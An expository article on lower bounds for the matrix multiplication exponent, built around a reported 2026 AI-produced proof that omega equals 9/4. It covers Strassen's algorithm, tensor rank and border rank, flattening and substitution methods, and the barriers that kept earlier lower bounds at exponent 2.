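# The 9/4 lower bound for matrix multiplication in OpenAI's November 2026 proof

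## What the matrix multiplication exponent is and what a lower bound on it must show

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices is one of the most frequent operations in computing. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written $\omega$ (omega), measures how fast the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows with $n$. It is the smallest number for which about $n^\omega$ operations suffice, where "about" allows an arbitrarily small increase in the exponent. Much of linear algebra depends on $\omega$. Holtz and Shomron (2009), in *Computational Complexity and Numerical Stability of Linear Problems*, explain why inverting a matrix or computing its determinant has the same exponent as multiplication.

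The method taught in school takes about $n^3$ operations, so $\omega$ is at most 3. The product has $n^2$ entries, so $\omega$ is at least 2. From 1969 on, mathematicians lowered the upper bound, and many expected it to reach 2. On 24 November 2026 the AI company OpenAI released a 111-page paper, produced by one of its models, with a proof that $\omega = 9/4$. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) gives an account of it. The upper bound, $\omega \le 9/4$, dates from October. The November paper added the lower bound, $\omega \ge 9/4$, which is the first proof that $\omega$ is larger than 2.

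### Eight products, then seven

Let $x_{ij}$ be the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of the first matrix, $y_{ij}$ that of the second and $z_{ij}$ that of their product. Then $z_{ij} = x_{i1}y_{1j} + x_{i2}y_{2j} + \dots + x_{in}y_{nj}$. Each of the product's $n^2$ entries takes $n$ multiplications and $n-1$ additions, so the whole product takes $n^3$ multiplications and $n^2(n-1)$ additions. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, that is eight multiplications and four additions.

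In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven multiplications. Bläser (2013), in *Fast Matrix Multiplication*, a survey of the field, writes the seven products as

$$
\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= (x_{11}+x_{22})(y_{11}+y_{22}), & p_2 &= (x_{21}+x_{22})\,y_{11},\\
p_3 &= x_{11}(y_{12}-y_{22}), & p_4 &= x_{22}(y_{21}-y_{11}),\\
p_5 &= (x_{11}+x_{12})\,y_{22}, & p_6 &= (x_{21}-x_{11})(y_{11}+y_{12}),\\
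p_7 &= (x_{12}-x_{22})(y_{21}+y_{22}),
\end{aligned}
$$

and the four entries of the answer are then

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_{11} &= p_1+p_4-p_5+p_7, & z_{12} &= p_3+p_5,\\
z_{21} &= p_2+p_4, & z_{22} &= p_1-p_2+p_3+p_6.
\end{aligned}
$$

The entry $z_{12}$ is the easiest to check: $x_{11}y_{12} - x_{11}y_{22} + x_{11}y_{22} + x_{12}y_{22}$, and the middle terms cancel.

For $2 \times 2$ matrices of numbers, saving one multiplication isn't worth fourteen extra additions. But the identity also works when the entries are themselves matrices, because every product keeps the factor from the first matrix on the left and the factor from the second on the right, so it never relies on $xy$ being equal to $yx$. To multiply two matrices of size $n = 2^\ell$, we can therefore cut each into four blocks and apply the identity to the blocks, which takes seven multiplications and eighteen additions of half-sized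 matrices. We then do each of the seven multiplications the same way, and continue until the blocks are single numbers. Bläser calculates that this takes $7^\ell$ multiplications and $6(7^\ell - 4^\ell)$ additions or subtractions in total. Since $\ell = \log_2 n$, the number of multiplications is $n^{\log_2 7}$, or about $n^{2.81}$, and the number of additions and subtractions grows at the same rate.

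Strassen's method saves operations only on large matrices. If every operation counts the same and the recursion runs down to single entries, it uses more operations than the schoolbook method at $n = 512$ (281 million against 268 million) and fewer at $n = 1024$ (1.97 billion against 2.15 billion). The number of additions in the identity affects where this crossover falls but not the power 2.81, which depends only on the seven multiplications. Theorists therefore count multiplications and mostly ignore additions.

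### Circuits and what they cost

A field is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by anything except zero. Examples are the complex numbers and the integers modulo 2, where $1+1=0$. An arithmetic circuit over a field is a fixed sequence of steps, called gates, each of which adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two quantities. Each quantity is an input, a constant from the field or the result of an earlier gate. A circuit that multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices takes their $2n^2$ entries as inputs and must produce all $n^2$ entries of the product.

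A nonscalar gate is a multiplication of two non-constant factors or a division by a non-constant. One common way to measure a circuit's size is to count only its nonscalar gates.

The exponent $\omega$ is the infimum (greatest lower bound) of all numbers $\tau$ such that circuits with $O(n^\tau)$ gates multiply $n \times n$ matrices. Here $O(n^\tau)$ means at most $C n^\tau$ gates, where the constant $C$ can be arbitrarily large but must be the same for every $n$. The definition uses an infimum because such circuits might exist for every $\tau > \omega$ but not for $\tau = \omega$. It ignores storage, rounding errors and the length of the numbers, as Holtz and Shomron point out, so $\omega$ is a poor guide to speed on an actual machine.

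### Matrix multiplication as a tensor

It is easier to prove things about a tensor than about a circuit, because a circuit's gates can combine in so many ways. A tensor is a three-way array of numbers, which can be pictured as a box of cells. It can encode any operation that is linear in each of two inputs, such as matrix multiplication. For $2 \times 2$ matrices, the box has four layers in each of its three directions. The layers in the first direction correspond to the entries of the first matrix, those in the second to the entries of the second matrix, and those in the third to the entries of the answer. Eight of the 64 cells hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. The following table, adapted from Bläser, shows the box from above, with each 1 replaced by the name of the output layer it lies in.

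| | $x_{11}$ | $x_{12}$ | $x_{21}$ | $x_{22}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_{11}$ | $z_{11}$ | | $z_{21}$ | |
| $y_{21}$ | | $z_{11}$ | | $z_{21}$ |
| $y_{12}$ | $z_{12}$ | | $z_{22}$ | |
| $y_{22}$ | | $z_{12}$ | | $z_{22}$ |

For general $n$, the matrix multiplication tensor, written $\langle n,n,n\rangle$, has a 1 wherever the three labels have the form $x_{ij}$, $y_{jk}$, $z_{ik}$. Each of the indices $i$, $j$ and $k$ appears on two of the three sides.

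The simplest tensors are built from three lists of numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$, with the product $u_a v_b w_c$ in cell $(a,b,c)$. Each one corresponds to a single multiplication. The list $u$ gives a combination of the $x$ entries, $v$ a combination of the $y$ entries, and $w$ the outputs that their product contributes to. For example, Strassen's $p_1$ multiplies $x_{11}+x_{22}$ by $y_{11}+y_{22}$ and contributes to $z_{11}$ and $z_{22}$, so all three of its lists are $(1,0,0,1)$.

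The rank of a tensor is the least number of simple terms that add up to it. For matrix multiplication, it is the least number of products in a bilinear algorithm, where each product multiplies a combination of $x$ entries by a combination of $y$ entries. Strassen's identity shows that the rank of $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$ is at most 7, and Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that it is exactly 7. Even for $\langle 3,3,3\rangle$, the rank was known only to lie between 19 and 23 when Bläser wrote in 2013.

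Counting only these products leads to the same $\omega$ as counting every operation. Suppose a bilinear algorithm for $m \times m$ matrices uses $r$ products and $c$ additions and multiplications by constants. Apply it recursively, and let $A(i)$ be the total number of operations for matrices of size $m^i$. Then

$$A(i) \le r\,A(i-1) + c\,m^{2(i-1)}.$$

At each level, the first term grows by a factor of $r$ and the second by a factor of $m^2$, which is smaller than $r$. The total is therefore at most a constant times $r^i$, and $c$ affects only the constant.

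### Why the rank is never below $n^\omega$

The product of two tensors, written $\otimes$, has a cell for each way of pairing an entry of the first with an entry of the second, and that cell holds the product of the two entries. For matrix multiplication, this is the block trick, so $\langle m,m,m\rangle \otimes \langle n,n,n\rangle = \langle mn,mn,mn\rangle$. The product of two simple terms is also simple, so the rank of a product is at most the product of the ranks.

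Now suppose that for one particular $n$ the rank of $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ is $r$. Multiply the tensor by itself until there are $N$ copies. The result is the tensor for matrices of size $n^N$, and its rank is at most $r^N$, which is the same number as $(n^N)^{\log_n r}$. For sizes between these powers one can fill up with zeros. Hence $\omega \le \log_n r$, or, turned round,

$$\text{rank of } \langle n,n,n\rangle \;\ge\; n^\omega \quad \text{for every } n.$$

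*Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) recalls that Strassen already used this inequality in 1969. The inequality has no unknown constant and does not require $n$ to be large, so a single algorithm for one small size gives a bound on $\omega$. The known 23 products for $3 \times 3$ matrices give only $\log_3 23 \approx 2.85$, which is worse than Strassen's bound, while 21 products would have given about 2.77.

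Approximation makes a second kind of rank. Bläser's example is the pair of expressions $a_0b_0$ and $a_0b_1 + a_1b_0$, which no exact bilinear algorithm computes with fewer than three products. But take the two products $P = a_0b_0$ and $Q = (a_0 + \varepsilon a_1)(b_0 + \varepsilon b_1)$. Then

$$\frac{Q-P}{\varepsilon} = a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 + \varepsilon\, a_1b_1,$$

and the error shrinks with $\varepsilon$. The border rank of a tensor is the least number of simple terms that approximate it as closely as one likes, so here the rank is 3 and the border rank 2. Over the integers modulo 2 no number is "small", and there $\varepsilon$ is a formal symbol. The approximate algorithm computes an expression in powers of $\varepsilon$, and the wanted tensor is the coefficient of the lowest power that appears.

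Extracting that coefficient exactly takes extra products, and their effect on the bound depends on whether one does this before or after taking powers of the tensor. Dario Bini and colleagues found that ten approximate products suffice to multiply a $2 \times 2$ matrix by a $2 \times 3$ matrix. Multiplying this tensor by its two rotated versions gives an approximate algorithm for $12 \times 12$ matrices with 1,000 products. Converting it to an exact algorithm at this point, by Bläser's rule, takes 10,000 products, more than the $12^3 = 1{,}728$ of the schoolbook method. If one instead takes the $N$th power first and then converts, the extra factor grows only like a fixed power of $N$, while the number of approximate products is $1{,}000^N$. As $N$ grows, the extra factor's effect on the exponent vanishes, so $\omega \le \log_{12} 1{,}000 \approx 2.78$. The same reasoning shows that the border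 rank of $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ is also never below $n^\omega$.

The asymptotic rank of a tensor is the limit, as $N$ grows, of the $N$th root of the rank of its $N$th power. It measures the average factor by which rank grows with each copy when many copies of the tensor are multiplied together. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) shows that the asymptotic rank of $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ is exactly $n^\omega$ for every $n$, by fitting powers of $\langle n,n,n\rangle$ between powers of $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$. The tensor $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$ has rank and border rank 7, and its asymptotic rank is $2^{9/4}$, about 4.76.

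### From circuits to products, at a factor of two

Rank covers only bilinear algorithms, but a useful lower bound should cover all circuits. A circuit might also multiply two $x$ entries together, or divide, and cancel the unwanted terms later. These operations sometimes reduce the number of multiplications needed. Multiplying a $2 \times 2$ matrix by a $2 \times 3$ matrix has rank 11, but ten nonscalar multiplications are enough over fields where $1+1 \ne 0$. The reduction is never more than half, and the proof of this in Bläser's survey has two steps.

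The first step, due to Strassen, removes the divisions. Take a circuit with $L$ nonscalar gates over an infinite field. Shift the inputs by constants chosen so that no denominator vanishes when the new variables are zero. Every intermediate result then has an expansion into a constant part, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. The outputs of matrix multiplication are quadratic, so everything beyond the quadratic part can go. Constant and linear parts cost nothing in this count. When a gate multiplies two quantities, the quadratic part of the result is

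$$u_0v_2 + u_1v_1 + u_2v_0,$$

where the subscripts give the degree, and since $u_0$ and $v_0$ are constants, only $u_1v_1$ is a nonscalar product. A division also leaves just one. What remains is a set of $L$ products of linear expressions, and every output is a combination of them.

The second step separates the two matrices. Each of the $L$ products has the form $(a+b)(c+d)$, where $a$ and $c$ involve only $x$ entries and $b$ and $d$ only $y$ entries. In the expansion $ac + ad + bc + bd$, the terms $ac$ and $bd$ must cancel in the outputs, because no entry of a matrix product contains an $x$ times an $x$ or a $y$ times a $y$. Dropping them leaves $ad$ and $bc$, which are two bilinear products for each original gate. A circuit with $L$ nonscalar gates therefore yields a bilinear algorithm with at most $2L$ products.

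A finite field may not have enough constants for the shift in the first step. But a circuit over a finite field is also a circuit over any larger field that contains it, and Holtz and Shomron note that passing to a larger field leaves $\omega$ unchanged. Together with the bound on the rank this gives

$$L \;\ge\; \tfrac12\, n^\omega$$

for every $n$, every field and every circuit. Any lower bound on $\omega$ thus becomes, at no further cost, a lower bound on the number of multiplications and divisions at each size.

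### What it takes to bound the exponent from below

One algorithm is enough to prove an upper bound on $\omega$. Strassen proved his by writing down seven products that suffice to multiply two $2 \times 2$ matrices. A lower bound must hold for every circuit, including those no one has thought of. To prove $\omega \ge \tau$, one must show that for every power $\sigma < \tau$ and every constant $C$, there is a size $n$ at which no circuit with at most $Cn^\sigma$ gates multiplies two $n \times n$ matrices.

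A lower bound on $\omega$ must hold for every algorithm, so it is stronger than a barrier, which is a proof that one method cannot do better than a certain value. For more than three decades, every improvement on $\omega$ came from analyzing one family of tensors, those of Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd, with refinements of the laser method. Li writes that in 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall showed that a broad version of this approach could never get below 2.3078. The October proof used a different route to show that $\omega$ is below 2.3078, which is consistent with their result. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) proved that the ingredients of the October proof cannot give anything better than 9/4. This barrier did not rule out $\omega = 2$.

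Exact results for small matrices do not settle $\omega$ either. Winograd's proof that $2 \times 2$ matrices need seven products does not imply $\omega \ge \log_2 7$, because the rank of a tensor's power can be much smaller than the power of its rank, and better algorithms for large matrices do exist. A lower bound on $\omega$ has to bound the rank of arbitrarily large powers. The classical argument does this by flattening the tensor into an ordinary matrix. For $\langle 2,2,2\rangle$, this matrix has one row for each of the four $x$ entries and one column for each of the sixteen pairs of a $y$ and a $z$ entry, and its rank is 4. Matrix rank is exactly multiplicative under $\otimes$ and never exceeds tensor rank, so the asymptotic rank is at least 4, and $\omega \ge \log_2 4 = 2$. The same argument gives no better bound at larger sizes, because the flattened $n \times n$ tensor has only $n^2$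 rows.

Other arguments give bounds above $n^2$, but only by a constant factor, as with Bläser's own bound of about $2.5n^2$. No bound of the form $cn^2$ affects the exponent, however large $c$ is, because the definition of $\omega$ permits any constant factor. For any $\delta > 0$, $n^{2+\delta}$ exceeds $cn^2$ once $n$ exceeds $c^{1/\delta}$. With $c$ equal to a million and $\delta = 0.1$, that threshold is $10^{60}$, yet a proof that matrix multiplication always needs a million times $n^2$ operations would still be compatible with $\omega = 2$. Even a bound of $n^2 \log n$ would be, since the logarithm grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$. To prove that $\omega$ is greater than 2, one must show that the number of operations per output entry grows like a power of $n$. For $\omega = 9/4$ that power is $n^{1/4}$, which reaches 10 when $n$ is ten thousand and 100 when $n$ is a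 hundred million.

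## Lower bounds before 2026, none of which raised the exponent above 2

Before November 2026, the best general lower bounds for multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices were about $3n^2$ products for exact bilinear algorithms and about $2n^2$ for approximate ones. Flattening easily gives $n^2$, so decades of work had improved the constant by a factor of three at most and left the exponent in the lower bound at 2. *Tensor Rank and Complexity* (2020) lists the border-rank bounds of the 2010s and notes that none of them improves on $\omega \ge 2$. Most of these results combine two techniques, flattening and substitution, and the case of $2 \times 2$ matrices is small enough to show both in full.

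### Seven products for 2 × 2 matrices

Flattening gives a lower bound because it turns a simple term into a matrix of rank 1, whose rows are all multiples of a single row. The rank of a sum of matrices is at most the sum of their ranks, so a sum of $r$ simple terms flattens to a matrix of rank at most $r$. In the flattened $\langle n,n,n\rangle$, the row for $x_{ij}$ has its 1s in the columns that pair $y_{jk}$ with $z_{ik}$. No two rows have a 1 in the same column, so the $n^2$ rows are independent and the tensor has rank at least $n^2$. The border rank is also at least $n^2$, since a limit of matrices of rank at most $r$ has rank at most $r$.

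For $2 \times 2$ matrices this gives 4, three short of the true value, 7. The substitution method proves the other three. It restricts the inputs so that one factor of a product becomes zero, which removes that product and leaves an algorithm for a smaller problem with one fewer product. Wang (2026), in *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields*, works out the example over the integers modulo 2, following a substitution by Hopcroft and Kerr. The version below is slightly simplified.

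Suppose an algorithm uses $r$ products. Pick one of them. Its left factor is some combination of $x_{11}, x_{12}, x_{21}, x_{22}$, and we allow only first matrices for which this combination is zero. A change of basis does not affect the rank, and up to such a change only two cases exist: either the allowed matrices are those with $x_{11} = 0$, or they are the symmetric ones. Both families contain all matrices with rows $(0, s)$ and $(s, t)$. So $r-1$ products are enough to compute

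$$
\begin{pmatrix} 0 & s\\ s & t\end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} y_{11} & y_{12}\\ y_{21} & y_{22}\end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} s\,y_{21} & s\,y_{22}\\ s\,y_{11}+t\,y_{21} & s\,y_{12}+t\,y_{22}\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Each of the two top entries is a single product. The algorithm obtains $s\,y_{21}$ as a combination of its own products, so we can put $s\,y_{21}$ in the place of one of them and still recover every output. The same goes for $s\,y_{22}$. That leaves $r-3$ other products, and these must produce the two bottom entries, give or take multiples of $s\,y_{21}$ and $s\,y_{22}$. Call the unknown multiples $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_4$. Flattened with one row for each $y$ entry, the remaining tensor is

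$$
\begin{array}{c|cccc}
 & s,z_{21} & s,z_{22} & t,z_{21} & t,z_{22}\\ \hline
y_{11} & 1 & 0 & 0 & 0\\
y_{12} & 0 & 1 & 0 & 0\\
y_{21} & \mu_1 & \mu_2 & 1 & 0\\
y_{22} & \mu_3 & \mu_4 & 0 & 1
\end{array}
$$

This matrix is triangular, so its rank is 4 whatever the $\mu$'s are. Hence $r - 3 \ge 4$, so $r \ge 7$. Wang's program tries all 16 choices of the $\mu$'s modulo 2, but the argument works over any field because the matrix is triangular.

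The number of cases grows rapidly with the size of the matrices. Wang's program checks all families of allowed $3 \times 3$ matrices, up to symmetry, and proves that multiplying two $3 \times 3$ matrices modulo 2 needs at least 20 products. The search took about 40 minutes on a laptop and improved the previous bound of 19, from 2003. For $4 \times 4$ matrices there are too many families to check this way.

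AI models had also begun to help with small formats by 2026. Shitov used GPT-5.6 to find a short proof that multiplying a $2\times 2$ matrix by a $2 \times m$ matrix needs at least $7m/2$ products, and Yang (2026) restates it in *New lower bounds on tensor rank…*. In the proof, an algorithm with $R$ products first computes $R$ numbers, and a linear map then turns them into the $2m$ entries of the answer. That map reaches every $2 \times m$ matrix, so the lists of numbers that it sends to zero, the cancelling lists, form a space of dimension $R - 2m$. Now let the first matrix have a single 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, and let the second have a zero top row. The answer is zero, so the $R$ products form a cancelling list. After a suitable change of basis, the products are all zero only if the second matrix is zero. Such second matrices form a space of dimension $m$, so $m \le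 R - 2m$ and $R \ge 3m$. Shitov found more lists of this kind and fitted three spaces of dimension $m$ into two copies of the space of cancelling lists. This gives $3m \le 2(R-2m)$, or $R \ge 7m/2$, which for $m=2$ is again Winograd's bound of 7. Yang used GPT-6 to extend the method to products of $n \times 2$ and $2 \times m$ matrices. For $n = m = 4$ it gives a lower bound of 25, one less than the number of products in the best known algorithm.

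### Larger flattenings and border rank

A bound on border rank has to hold for approximate algorithms as well, and for a long time the record was Strassen's $\tfrac32 n^2$ from 1983. His argument starts from the fact that matrices do not commute. Fix a first matrix $A$. Multiplying by $A$ is then a linear map on the $n^2$ entries of the second matrix, which we can write as an $n^2 \times n^2$ matrix $M_A$. If an algorithm had only $n^2$ products, a single change of basis would make all the $M_A$ diagonal, and diagonal matrices commute. But $M_P M_Q$ and $M_Q M_P$ differ whenever $PQ$ and $QP$ do. Strassen turned this into an inequality, given by Massarenti and Raviolo (2012), in *On the rank of $n\times n$ matrix multiplication*, which for matrix multiplication reads

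$$\text{border rank} \;\ge\; n^2 + \tfrac12\,\text{rank}(M_PM_Q - M_QM_P) \;=\; n^2 + \tfrac{n}{2}\,\text{rank}(PQ-QP).$$

The bound is largest when $PQ - QP$ is invertible, and it is then $\tfrac32 n^2$. For $n=2$, let $P$ be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and $-1$, and let $Q$ swap the two coordinates. Then $PQ - QP$ has rows $(0,2)$ and $(-2,0)$, so it is invertible over the complex numbers, and the border rank is at least $4 + 2 = 6$. Thomas Lickteig improved the general bound to $\tfrac32 n^2 + \tfrac n2 - 1$ in 1985.

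No better general bound appeared until Landsberg and Ottaviani (2011), in *New lower bounds for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, reached $2n^2 - n$ over the complex numbers. They saw Strassen's argument as a flattening into a larger matrix. Take three slices $S_0, S_1, S_2$ of the tensor, each an $n^2 \times n^2$ matrix, and arrange them as

$$
\begin{pmatrix} S_1 & -S_0 & 0\\ S_2 & 0 & -S_0\\ 0 & S_2 & -S_1\end{pmatrix}.
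$$

A simple term contributes at most 2 to the rank of this arrangement, and the arrangement has $3n^2$ rows. If it has full rank, the tensor therefore has border rank at least $3n^2/2$. Landsberg and Ottaviani used $2p+1$ slices in place of three. The arrangement then has $\binom{2p+1}{p}n^2$ rows and a simple term contributes at most $\binom{2p}{p}$, so full rank gives

$$\text{border rank} \;\ge\; \frac{2p+1}{p+1}\,n^2 = \Bigl(2 - \frac{1}{p+1}\Bigr)n^2 .$$

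With five slices the factor is 5/3. For $p = n-1$ they found slices for which the arrangement has full rank, which gives a lower bound of $2n^2 - n$. The factor stays below 2 for any number of slices.

Landsberg and Michałek (2016), in *A $2n^2-log(n)-1$ lower bound for the border rank of matrix multiplication*, improved the bound from $2n^2 - n$ to $2n^2 - \lceil \log_2 n\rceil - 1$ by adding a form of substitution. For $n = 1{,}000$, this raises it from 1,999,000 to 1,999,989. Substitution is weaker for border rank because one cannot choose which combinations of entries to set to zero and must allow for the worst choice. Landsberg and Michałek used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to move the worst choice into a staircase of cells in one corner of the matrix, where they could check that the large flattening still had nearly full rank. They also wrote that no existing technique appeared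 able to prove even $2n^2$.

Lower bounds for rectangular products improved no faster. For a $2 \times 22$ matrix times a $22 \times 22$ matrix, *New lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the 3x3 determinant* (2019) proves that the border rank is at least 514. Flattening alone gives a lower bound of 484, and the best general construction uses 847 multiplications.

### Up to 3n² for exact algorithms

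Substitution gives stronger lower bounds against exact algorithms. According to Shpilka's *Lower Bounds for Matrix Product*, Brockett and Dobkin proved in 1978 that the rank is at least $2n^2 - 1$ over any field. Lafon and Winograd extended this to quadratic circuits, in which each product multiplies two linear expressions that may mix $x$ and $y$ entries. In 1989 Nader Bshouty proved a lower bound of $\tfrac52 n^2 - O(n \log n)$ for quadratic circuits over the two-element field. Bläser's *A 5/2n2-lower bound for the rank…* (1999) proved a lower bound of $\tfrac52 n^2 - 3n$ for the rank over every field.

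Landsberg's *New lower bounds for the rank of matrix multiplication* (2012) rephrases Bläser's proof as a way of adding nearly $n^2$ to a border-rank bound. The left factors of an algorithm's products must include $n^2$ linearly independent ones. Otherwise some nonzero first matrix would make every left factor zero, and the algorithm would return zero for every second matrix. Setting all but $d$ of these independent factors to zero removes at least $n^2 - d$ products and restricts the first matrix to a space of dimension $d$. If multiplication by matrices from this space still needs $r$ products, the original algorithm had at least $r + n^2 - d$.

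So $d$ should be small and $r$ large. Strassen's argument gives $r = \tfrac32 n^2$ as long as the space contains matrices for which certain polynomials in the entries are nonzero. A nonzero polynomial of degree $k$ has a term with at most $k$ variables, so it remains nonzero when all but $k$ well-chosen variables are set to zero. Bläser needed three polynomials of degree $n$, so $d = 3n$ and the total is $\tfrac32 n^2 + n^2 - 3n$.

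A lower bound of $\tfrac52 n^2 - 3n$ on the multiplications in a bilinear algorithm implies a lower bound of only about $1.25n^2$ on the nonscalar gates in a circuit, because the two counts differ by at most a factor of two. *Beyond the Alder-Strassen bound* (2005) proved the full $\tfrac52 n^2 - 3n$ for the number of nonscalar gates, which is called the multiplicative complexity.

Landsberg replaced Strassen's $\tfrac32 n^2$ by the newer border-rank bound and obtained, over the complex numbers,

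$$\text{rank} \;\ge\; \Bigl(3 - \frac{1}{p+1}\Bigr)n^2 - \Bigl(1 + 2p\tbinom{2p}{p-1}\Bigr)n \qquad\text{for every } p \le n-1.$$

A larger $p$ improves the leading factor but makes the correction much larger. If $p$ grows very slowly with $n$, the bound is $3n^2 - o(n^2)$, where $o(n^2)$ is a term that becomes negligible next to $n^2$. Massarenti and Raviolo reduced the correction. One version of their bound, $\tfrac83 n^2 - 7n$, beats Bläser's when $n$ exceeds 24, and for $n=1{,}000$ their general formula gives 2,724,000. Some older papers quote smaller corrections, which are wrong. Landsberg explains that a preprint contained a mistake, which an earlier paper by Massarenti and Raviolo repeated.

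Shpilka had already obtained the factor 3 over the two-element field by a different method, using error-correcting codes. In an algorithm with $m$ products, each first matrix $A$ determines $m$ bits, the values of the left factors. Only the products whose bit is 1 can contribute to the answer. If $A$ is invertible, $AY$ can be any $n \times n$ matrix as the second matrix $Y$ varies, so at least $n^2$ of the bits must be 1. Because the bits depend linearly on $A$, the bit strings of two matrices whose difference is invertible differ in at least $n^2$ places.

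Shpilka then finds about $n^{1/3}$ matrices such that any two have an invertible difference and, in a set of $n^2$ independent left factors, all but $O(n^{5/3})$ vanish on every matrix. All the strings have a 0 in the positions of these vanishing factors, so they can differ only in the other positions. By the Plotkin bound, a standard result on codes, many bit strings cannot all differ from each other in much more than half of their positions. So there must be nearly $2n^2$ other positions, and $m \ge 3n^2 - O(n^{5/3})$. Shpilka proves the same bound for quadratic circuits.

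With more than two symbols, strings can differ in a larger share of their positions, so the argument is weaker. For a field with a prime number $p$ of elements, Shpilka instead refines Bläser's method and gets a factor of $2.5 + 1.5/(p^3-1)$, which is about 2.56 for $p = 3$.

*On Multilinear Forms* (2018) uses the bias of a tensor over the two-element field instead of flattening or substitution. The bias measures how unevenly the associated polynomial takes the values 0 and 1 on random inputs. A tensor of low rank has a large bias, so the small bias of matrix multiplication gives a lower bound on its rank. This bound, about $1.8n^2$, is weaker than Shpilka's.

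### Counting additions, with bounded constants

All these results count only products. Ran Raz's *On the complexity of matrix product* (2003) counts every gate, including additions, and proves that a circuit over the real or complex numbers needs at least a constant times $n^2 \log n$ gates if it never multiplies by a constant of absolute value greater than 1.

Raz's argument depends on the restriction to bounded constants. Once one of the two matrices is fixed, the circuit computes a linear map of the other, and Raz bounds the number of gates that such a map requires. Proofs of this kind use how far the map stretches space. With bounded constants, each gate can stretch it only a little, but a single multiplication by a huge constant could stretch it as much as many such gates. The definition of $\omega$ permits constants of any size, so Raz's bound does not apply to it. *Lower Bounds on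 the Bounded Coefficient Complexity of Bilinear Maps* reports Bernard Chazelle's defence of the restriction, that representing numbers finitely is essentially the same as bounding the constants. This is reasonable for computers, but even if the bound held without the restriction, its factor of $\log n$ would leave the exponent at 2.

Raz also proved a bound that exceeds $n^2$ by a power of $n$ for shallow circuits of the same restricted type. If the circuit has depth $d$, meaning that its longest chain of gates has length $d$, its size is at least of order $n^{2 + 1/O(d)}$. Raz and Shpilka (2000), in *Lower Bounds for Matrix Product, in Bounded Depth Circuits with Arbitrary Gates*, had proved superlinear bounds for constant-depth circuits without restricting the gates. Neither result rules out the fast algorithms, because they are recursive and their depth grows at least like $\log n$. At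 that depth, the extra factor $n^{1/O(d)}$ is at most a constant.

The following table sets out the general bounds and what each of them counts.

| Lower bound | Quantity | Field | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n^2$ | rank and border rank | any | flattening |
| $2n^2 - 1$ | rank | any | Brockett and Dobkin, 1978 |
| $2.5n^2 - O(n\log n)$ | products in quadratic circuits | two elements | Bshouty, 1989 |
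| $2.5n^2 - 3n$ | rank | any | Bläser, 1999 |
| $2.5n^2 - 3n$ | nonscalar gates | any | *Beyond the Alder-Strassen bound*, 2005 |
| $3n^2 - O(n^{5/3})$ | rank; products in quadratic circuits | two elements | Shpilka |
| $\bigl(2.5 + \tfrac{1.5}{p^3-1}\bigr)n^2 - o(n^2)$ | rank | $p$ elements, $p$ prime | Shpilka |
| $3n^2 - o(n^2)$ | rank | complex numbers | Landsberg, 2012 |
| $1.5n^2$ | border rank | complex numbers | Strassen, 1983 |
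| $1.5n^2 + n/2 - 1$ | border rank | complex numbers | Lickteig, 1985 |
| $2n^2 - n$ | border rank | complex numbers | Landsberg and Ottaviani, 2011 |
| $2n^2 - \lceil\log_2 n\rceil - 1$ | border rank | complex numbers | Landsberg and Michałek, 2016 |
| order of $n^2\log n$ | all gates, constants at most 1 in absolute value | real or complex numbers | Raz, 2003 |

### Why larger flattenings could not help

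Landsberg and Ottaviani suspected in 2011 that translating tensor problems into matrix problems would never give more than roughly $3n^2$, the total number of entries in the two inputs and the output. In *Barriers for Rank Methods in Arithmetic Complexity* (2017), Efremenko, Garg and colleagues define a rank method as any linear rule that turns tensors into matrices. If the rule turns every simple tensor into a matrix of rank at most $r$, and turns a tensor $T$ into a matrix of rank $R$, then $T$ has rank at least $R/r$. Ordinary flattening is the case $r = 1$, and the arrangement of three slices above has $r = 2$. The matrices may be any size, and the rule need not be explicit. They proved, for all sufficiently large fields, that no rank method gives a bound above $8N$ for a three-way tensor with sides of length $N$. For matrix multiplication $N = n^2$, so the ceiling is $8n^2$.

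The proof uses only linear algebra. Applying the rule to a simple tensor whose lists $u$, $v$ and $w$ consist of unknowns gives a matrix of polynomials, each linear in $u$, in $v$ and in $w$. This matrix has rank at most $r$ whatever numbers replace the unknowns, so over a large field its rank as a matrix of polynomials is also at most $r$. It is therefore a sum of $r$ pieces, each a column times a row, whose entries may be ratios of polynomials. Efremenko and colleagues show that $8r$ pieces are enough to make all the entries polynomials, with each of $u$, $v$ and $w$ appearing in either the column or the row of a piece but not both.

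Three lists are divided between a column and a row, so one of the two gets at most one list. That column or row is then a combination of at most $N$ fixed vectors, with the unknowns as coefficients. The $8r$ pieces together use at most $8rN$ fixed vectors, which do not depend on the choice of simple tensor. Every tensor is a sum of simple ones and the rule is linear, so the same vectors work for every tensor. The matrix of any tensor therefore has rank at most $8rN$, and dividing by $r$ gives $8N$.

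Most tensors with sides of length $N$ have rank about $N^2/3$, so for large $N$ the bounds from rank methods are too low by a factor that grows with $N$. Since $8n^2$ is only a constant times $n^2$, no rank method could have shown that $\omega > 2$. *More barriers for rank methods, via a "numeric to symbolic" transfer* (2019) showed that the barrier also applies to methods for extending rank bounds from tensors with few sides to tensors with more.

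Substitution is also limited, though it is not a rank method. It adds products to the lower bound by setting variables to zero, and it eventually runs out of variables. Landsberg and Michałek put the naive limit at $3m - 3$ for a tensor with three sides of length $m$, which is $3n^2 - 3$ for matrix multiplication. They showed that the version for border rank cannot quite reach this limit.

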